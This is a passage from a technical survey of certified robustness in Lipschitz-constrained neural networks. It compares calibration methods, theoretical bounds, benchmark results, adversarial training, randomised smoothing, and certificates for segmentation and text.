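| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 1.2 |

Between L = 4 and L = 128, clean accuracy rises by ten points while certified robust accuracy falls almost to zero. But L = 1 is worse than L = 4 on every measure, so tightening the constraint does not always improve robustness. At L = 128, about a third of the images are still classified correctly under the attack at radius 0.5, but fewer than 1% are certified at a radius less than a third as large. Much of the loss in certified accuracy at L = 128 is probably due to a loose bound rather than actual fragility. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 93.0% clean accuracy, more than four points above the network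 with the loosest constraint. Increasing L does not close that gap, though the architectures also differ.

LiST chooses L automatically. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on held-out images, then replaces L with L/T. This tightens the constraint when the network is overconfident (T > 1) and loosens it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another. L settled at 25.0 on CIFAR-100 and 14.7 on Tiny-ImageNet.

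Dividing the scores by T after training would also calibrate a network, but rescaling doesn't change the certified radii. During training, L also affects what the network learns. Chiron and colleagues found that a network trained with L = 1 needed its scores multiplied by 1.85 to be calibrated, far less than the factor of about 32 expected from the best fixed L.

Calibration is a reasonable way to choose a balance between clean accuracy and robustness, but it does not remove the trade-off. LiST needs an offset in the loss to gain robustness, and an offset of 3 lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points. The certified accuracy of plain LiST is also uncertain, because the paper reports 34.5% for CIFAR-10 in one table and 25.8% in another at the same L.

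### Network size and noisy labels

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy labels with a smooth function takes a very large network. Let n be the number of training examples, d the input dimension and p the number of parameters. If the mean squared training error is below the noise level by some amount ε, then with high probability

L ≥ ε · √(nd/p), up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

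The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The inputs, scaled to a typical length of about 1, come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that satisfy isoperimetry. This means that a Lipschitz function is almost constant over nearly all of each distribution, as happens with a high-dimensional Gaussian.
- The labels contain noise that the input does not explain.
- The parameters are bounded, and small changes to them change the function only a little.

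The proof is a counting argument. A fixed function with a small L is nearly constant on each part of the mixture, so the chance that it matches the noise in n labels is roughly exp(−ndε²/L²). A network with p parameters can produce about exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about ndε²/L², and solving for L gives the law.

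CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 pixel values each. About 50,000 parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but with p = 50,000, √(nd/p) is about 55. Reducing it to 1 takes about 154 million parameters, d times as many. Because the formula omits constants, it gives how the required number of parameters grows, but not the number a particular network needs. Real images also vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, which would lower the requirement.

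Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 and a random 10% of them are wrong. Predicting the average label for each input leaves a squared error of 0.36, which is the noise level. A network that is too small for its L cannot get much below 0.36, so it cannot fit the wrong labels with outputs near 1 and −1. It can still match their signs with outputs near 0, as Béthune and colleagues' network did with random labels. The law does not apply in that case because the squared error stays near 1.

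Failing to memorise wrong labels lowers training accuracy but does not necessarily lower accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The law does not apply when the input fully determines the label, as in Yang and colleagues' separated classes. The network size it gives is necessary for a small Lipschitz constant but not sufficient, since a large network can still be steep.

### Too little data for robust features

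Network size does not currently seem to limit the performance of 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network for 3,000 epochs, without data augmentation and with a loss that demanded large margins. Both fitted the training images robustly, and the fully connected network had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on them even at radius 1. However, both did much worse on test images.

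Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in adversarial training, which lowers local slopes without certifying a bound on them. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images, compared with 93.8% on test images for an ordinarily trained network. Dropout helped some of the robust methods. For example, it raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

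More training data helps more reliably. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and made more passes through the smaller ones to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. Increasing only the computation had much less effect. The gains continued with up to a million generated images, but for a 1-Lipschitz network of fixed size they eventually levelled off.

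They also construct a task that shows why robustness can need so much more data than accuracy. Every coordinate of the input except the last is randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. A classifier that reads the last coordinate is always right, but a tiny perturbation defeats it. A perfectly robust classifier exists for every rule, but training one requires learning the rule, and knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict the others. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 random coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so averaged over all possible rules, no learning method can exceed a robust accuracy of 50.6%.

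CIFAR-10 partly resembles this task. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained an ordinary and a 1-Lipschitz network on different sets of components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
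| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The components from 513 onwards contain only 2% of the variance but are enough for 85% clean accuracy. A classifier with useful certified radii cannot rely on them, because a small perturbation can overwrite them. It has to learn from the larger variations, where 50,000 training images leave the correct labels of new images much less certain.

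This also limits how useful class separation is in practice. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would be accurate and robust if the training set were dense enough. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 28 effective dimensions, based on how quickly nearest-neighbour distances shrink as the dataset grows. Bringing the typical nearest neighbour to within a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

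## How much accuracy do constrained networks give up in practice?

On CIFAR-10, the most accurate published Lipschitz network has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-18. On ImageNet, the best one reaches 57.0%, about 19 percentage points below an ordinary ResNet-50. Certified robust accuracy is lower, at 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on ImageNet, even for a Euclidean radius of 36/255, which is a very small change to an image.

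### What a radius of 36/255 means

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks rescale these values to lie between 0 and 1, so one step is 1/255. With a budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, an attacker can change a single colour value by 36 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads the budget evenly can change each of them by 36/√3,072, or 0.65 of a step. The attacker could instead change 36² = 1,296 values by one whole step each.

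The same radius allows less change per value on a larger image. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so a radius of 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.09 of a 1/255 step. A radius of 1 changes each by 0.66 of a step, about the same as 36/255 does on CIFAR-10.

### The current figures

The table compares LipNeXt, from Hu and colleagues, with BRONet, from Lai and colleagues. All accuracies are percentages, and the last three columns give certified robust accuracy at each Euclidean radius. "Generated" means the training set included images from a diffusion model.

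| Data set and network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ordinary ResNet-18 | 11M | 93.0 | – | – | – |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
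| CIFAR-100: ordinary ResNet-18 | 11M | about 76 | – | – | – |
| BRONet | 68M | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| BRONet, generated | 68M | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| LipNeXt, generated | 512M | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet: BRONet | 75M | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet: ordinary ResNet-50 | 26M | about 76 | – | – | – |
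| BRONet | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| BRONet, generated | 86M | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

The 93.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18 comes from Chiron and colleagues. The two figures of "about 76" are typical results for those networks. No later deterministic method appears to have beaten LipNeXt at these radii.

The near-tie on CIFAR-10 makes the Lipschitz network look better than it is, because it has about 45 times as many parameters as the ResNet-18 and was trained on generated images. The near-tie also depends on doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters, which raised clean accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7% with generated data at both sizes. Without generated data, quadrupling LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters added only 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, gaps of 12 to 19 points remain.

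LipNeXt's lead over BRONet on ImageNet depends on whether BRONet was trained on generated images. When neither model uses them, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is 3.6 percentage points higher. BRONet trained with generated images is only 0.5 points behind and has less than a twentieth of LipNeXt's parameters.

To certify predictions at the larger radius of 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a second two-billion-parameter LipNeXt for larger margins. It certifies 22.4% of the test images, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet, but its clean accuracy is 41.0%, 16 points below the first LipNeXt's.

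### What narrowed the gap

Generated training data made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. When Hu and colleagues added it to the training set of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, clean accuracy rose by 3.2 points. Certified accuracy rose by 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. The generated set that Lai and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has 4 million images, 80 times as many as the original training set. On ImageNet, which is already much larger, 2 million generated images raised BRONet's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 3 points each.

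Without extra data, larger networks eventually overfit. Hu and colleagues found that making LipNeXt still larger kept improving its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy. This effect begins to appear in the table's CIFAR-10 results, where the 256-million-parameter network has lower certified accuracy at 108/255 than the 64-million-parameter one.

Larger networks still reach higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues varied the width and depth of LipNeXt on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 layers, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 channels raised accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling it again raised accuracy to 30.0%. Each doubling quadruples the number of weights, and the gains had not begun to shrink. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers added 3.8 points, but going from 32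 to 128 added only 0.6. With the total fixed at a billion parameters, every combination of width and depth they tried scored between 28.6% and 30.0%.

Changes to the loss and the layers have had smaller effects. Lai and colleagues started from LiResNet on ImageNet and made three changes, one after another:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
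| with the logit annealing loss | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| and norm-based pooling | 48.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| and BRO layers | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |

The pooling step shrinks the image by replacing small blocks of values with their Euclidean norms, whereas LiResNet uses a learned layer. The new loss contributed more than half of the improvement at 36/255. In a smaller network on CIFAR-10, replacing plain cross-entropy with it raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

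The type of constrained layer has little effect on accuracy. Lai and colleagues put seven types into the same architecture and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with generated data. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. LOT scored lowest, and its memory needs limited it to two layers in the main part of the network. Details of LipNeXt's design, such as its adjustable activation and the signal that marks each pixel's position, each add about a percentage point. Prach and Lampert found that fully connected and convolutional 1-Lipschitz networks perform very similarly after long enough training, although convolutions greatly help ordinary image networks.

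### Adversarial training

Adversarial training usually gives higher accuracy under attack than a Lipschitz constraint does, but it does not prove that the network is robust. Chiron and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Accuracy under attack was 0.3% for the ordinary network, 61.9% for the adversarially trained one, and 53.0% for their most robust Lipschitz network. On clean images, the adversarially trained network was 87.0% accurate and the Lipschitz network 76.9%.

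Stronger Lipschitz networks come closer. Lai and colleagues attacked a smaller BRONet, with 81.1% clean accuracy, and compared the results with its certificates:

| Radius | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 |

BRONet's 62.6% is for perturbations of size 108/255, or about 0.42, while the adversarially trained ResNet-18's 61.9% is for perturbations of size 0.5. BRONet loses about 7 points for each further 36/255, so at 0.5 it would probably keep about 59%, 3 points less than the ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 also has higher clean accuracy and far fewer parameters.

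The difference between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grows from 6 points to 22, so at larger radii many images have no certificate even though a strong attack fails on them. For these images, either the global bound is too loose or the attack misses perturbations that would change the prediction.

Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarial training result on CIFAR-10 is 74% accuracy under attack, from a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues that used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Prach and Lampert note that this study limits perturbations in the maximum norm rather than the Euclidean norm, and the usual limit there is 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that much gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, twelve times 36/255. BRONet's accuracy under such attacks is only 21.0%. Projections by Bartoldson and colleagues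 suggest that even adversarial training will level off at around 90% accuracy under attack, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what they used.

Among methods that certify in the maximum norm, Lai and colleagues list STAPS, which certifies 62.7% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 with a clean accuracy of 79.8%. BRONet cannot certify more than 42.5% there, because a change of 2/255 in every value has a Euclidean length of 0.43, slightly more than 108/255. But its accuracy under attack at 2/255 is 68.8%, so it may be about as robust as STAPS even though its certified accuracy is lower. At 8/255, BRONet is clearly less robust than another maximum-norm method, interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit can take. That method certifies 35.3% of images, more than BRONet classifies correctly under attack, though its clean accuracy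 is only 48.9%.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, without constraining its weights. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies all of them and returns the most common label. If the noisy copies get the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the certified Euclidean radius is

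(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz constraint. Averaging over noise blurs the classifier so much that Ψ⁻¹ of each class's probability cannot change faster than 1/σ, however steep the original network is.

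Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so we estimate them from a sample of noisy copies. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being false, and it needs a large sample. Suppose we accept a 0.1% chance of error and every copy gets the same label. With 1,000 copies we can conclude only that p_A is at least 99.3%, and for σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed 0.62. With 100,000 copies that limit rises only to 0.95. Hu and colleagues say that certifying an image usually requires thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network, which is why most studies test at most 1,000 images. They also consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates too high for security-critical uses.

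In return, smoothing certifies far more of ImageNet. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, 2022) used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying, and reached 71% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Hu and colleagues do not give a figure for 0.5, but neither of their ImageNet networks could reach 71%. The first certifies 41.2% at a radius of 0.14 and cannot certify more at 0.5, and the second classifies only 41.0% of clean images correctly.

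Smoothing results in other norms can look even better. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives a certified accuracy of 81.8% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, but this radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to the colour values. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.054 reaches that sum when spread evenly over all 3,072 values, so the certificate covers all Euclidean perturbations only up to that length, which is less than half of 36/255. It is the better guarantee against changes to a few pixels, since it allows any three colour values to change completely.

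### Segmentation

A segmentation network labels each pixel of an image, for example as "road" or "person". In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, and tested it on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

Massena and colleagues first trained the constrained network for accuracy alone, and it labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for the same design without the constraint. The gap was wider on mean intersection over union, where the scores were 51.8% and 64.6%. This measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by the area they cover together, then averages over the classes, so small classes count as much as large ones. Despite the lower accuracy, the constrained network's margins were still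 too small for useful certificates, so they trained another with a loss that favoured larger margins.

The certificate uses the fact that one perturbation has to cause all the errors in an image. Each correctly labelled pixel has a certified radius, calculated from its margin as in ordinary classification. The scores of all the pixels together can move by at most L times the length of the perturbation, so an attacker can change a group of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most the square of that length. Suppose three pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. A perturbation of length 0.10 could change any one of them, and perhaps the first two together, since 0.0036 + 0.0064 = 0.01, but not all three. Sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squares gives an upper limit on the number of errors.

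Massena and colleagues compared this with SegCertify, a smoothing method, on an unconstrained network:

| Radius | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Passes per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 81.8 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 53.5 | 60 | 60 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 83.1 | 80 | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 77.3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 38.9 | 60 | 60 s |
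| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.8 | 120 | 63 s |

With enough samples, SegCertify is more accurate, by 7.5 points at the larger radius, but it takes about 600 times as long. It was so slow that it was tested on only 100 images. A second test compared the certificates alone by applying both methods to the same Lipschitz network, trained on pictures of pets. There, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to beat the Lipschitz certificate.

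These radii are tiny for images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. A radius of 0.10 allows about 650 of the 3.1 million colour values to change by one step each. Pixel accuracy can also obscure weak guarantees for small objects. On Cityscapes, the intersection over union for "person" was 47.4% on clean images, but the guaranteed minimum was 31.8% at a radius of 0.01 and only 3.8% at 0.10, even though the network can still certify most of a street scene at 0.10.

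The guarantees were also weak for finding polyps in endoscopy images. The certificate ensured only that an attacker could make the network miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels at a radius of 0.10, and at most 87% at 0.30.

Training speed was less of an obstacle. With batches of 30 small images, the Lipschitz network took 2.4 times as long per step as the unconstrained one. With batches of 100, it took only 9% longer, because the work of constraining the weights is the same for any batch size.

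### Text

Text needs a different measure of distance because letters cannot change by fractional amounts. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that uses an extension of the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Turning "not" into "now" takes one edit. The method bounds how much each layer's output can change per edit, so one pass through the network can certify a prediction against a certain number of edits. That number cannot be compared with a Euclidean radius. A guarantee over a few edits does not cover paraphrases, which can change most of the letters while preserving the meaning.

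### Why kernel machines are missing from the table

Cranko and colleagues tested their Nyström-constrained kernel machines only on small data sets and reported no certified accuracies. Their method is hard to extend to ImageNet.

The first difficulty is the number of training points. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so its kernel matrix has 1.6 trillion entries, or about 6.5 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. Representing each image by its kernel values with 1,000 landmarks, as Cranko and colleagues did for MNIST, reduces this to 1.28 billion numbers, but each class's score then has only 1,000 adjustable weights. The Lipschitz constraint becomes the larger burden, because its sampled derivative matrices have one entry for every combination of landmark, input coordinate and class. With 1,000 landmarks, that is about 8 million entries for MNIST and 150 billion for ImageNet. A program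 doesn't have to store them all at once, but it must use them repeatedly during training, and the greedy method retrains the model each time it adds landmarks.

Fixed features are probably the more basic limit. A neural network learns which patterns in an image matter, but with a kernel, the measure of similarity between images is fixed before training begins. The Gaussian kernel uses only the Euclidean distance between two images, which can be large even when they show the same object. This may be why Yadav and colleagues' Gaussian machine did poorly on photographed house numbers. Cranko and colleagues took features from an ordinary residual network on CIFAR-10, but this leaves the photographs themselves uncertified. If a 1-Lipschitz network supplied the features instead, the certificate would cover the pixels, but the kernel machine would only replace the network's last layer.

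The theorem that keeps the number of landmarks manageable applies only to product kernels, which compare two images one coordinate at a time. If every coordinate uses the same one-dimensional kernel, shuffling the pixels of all the images in the same way leaves every kernel value unchanged, so the kernel values contain no information about which pixels are neighbours. Kernels that compare whole patches of an image would use this information, but they are not products over pixels, so the theorem does not cover them. It is unclear how much accuracy is lost without it. Fully connected networks also have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, and Prach and Lampert found that they certify about as many images as convolutional networks.
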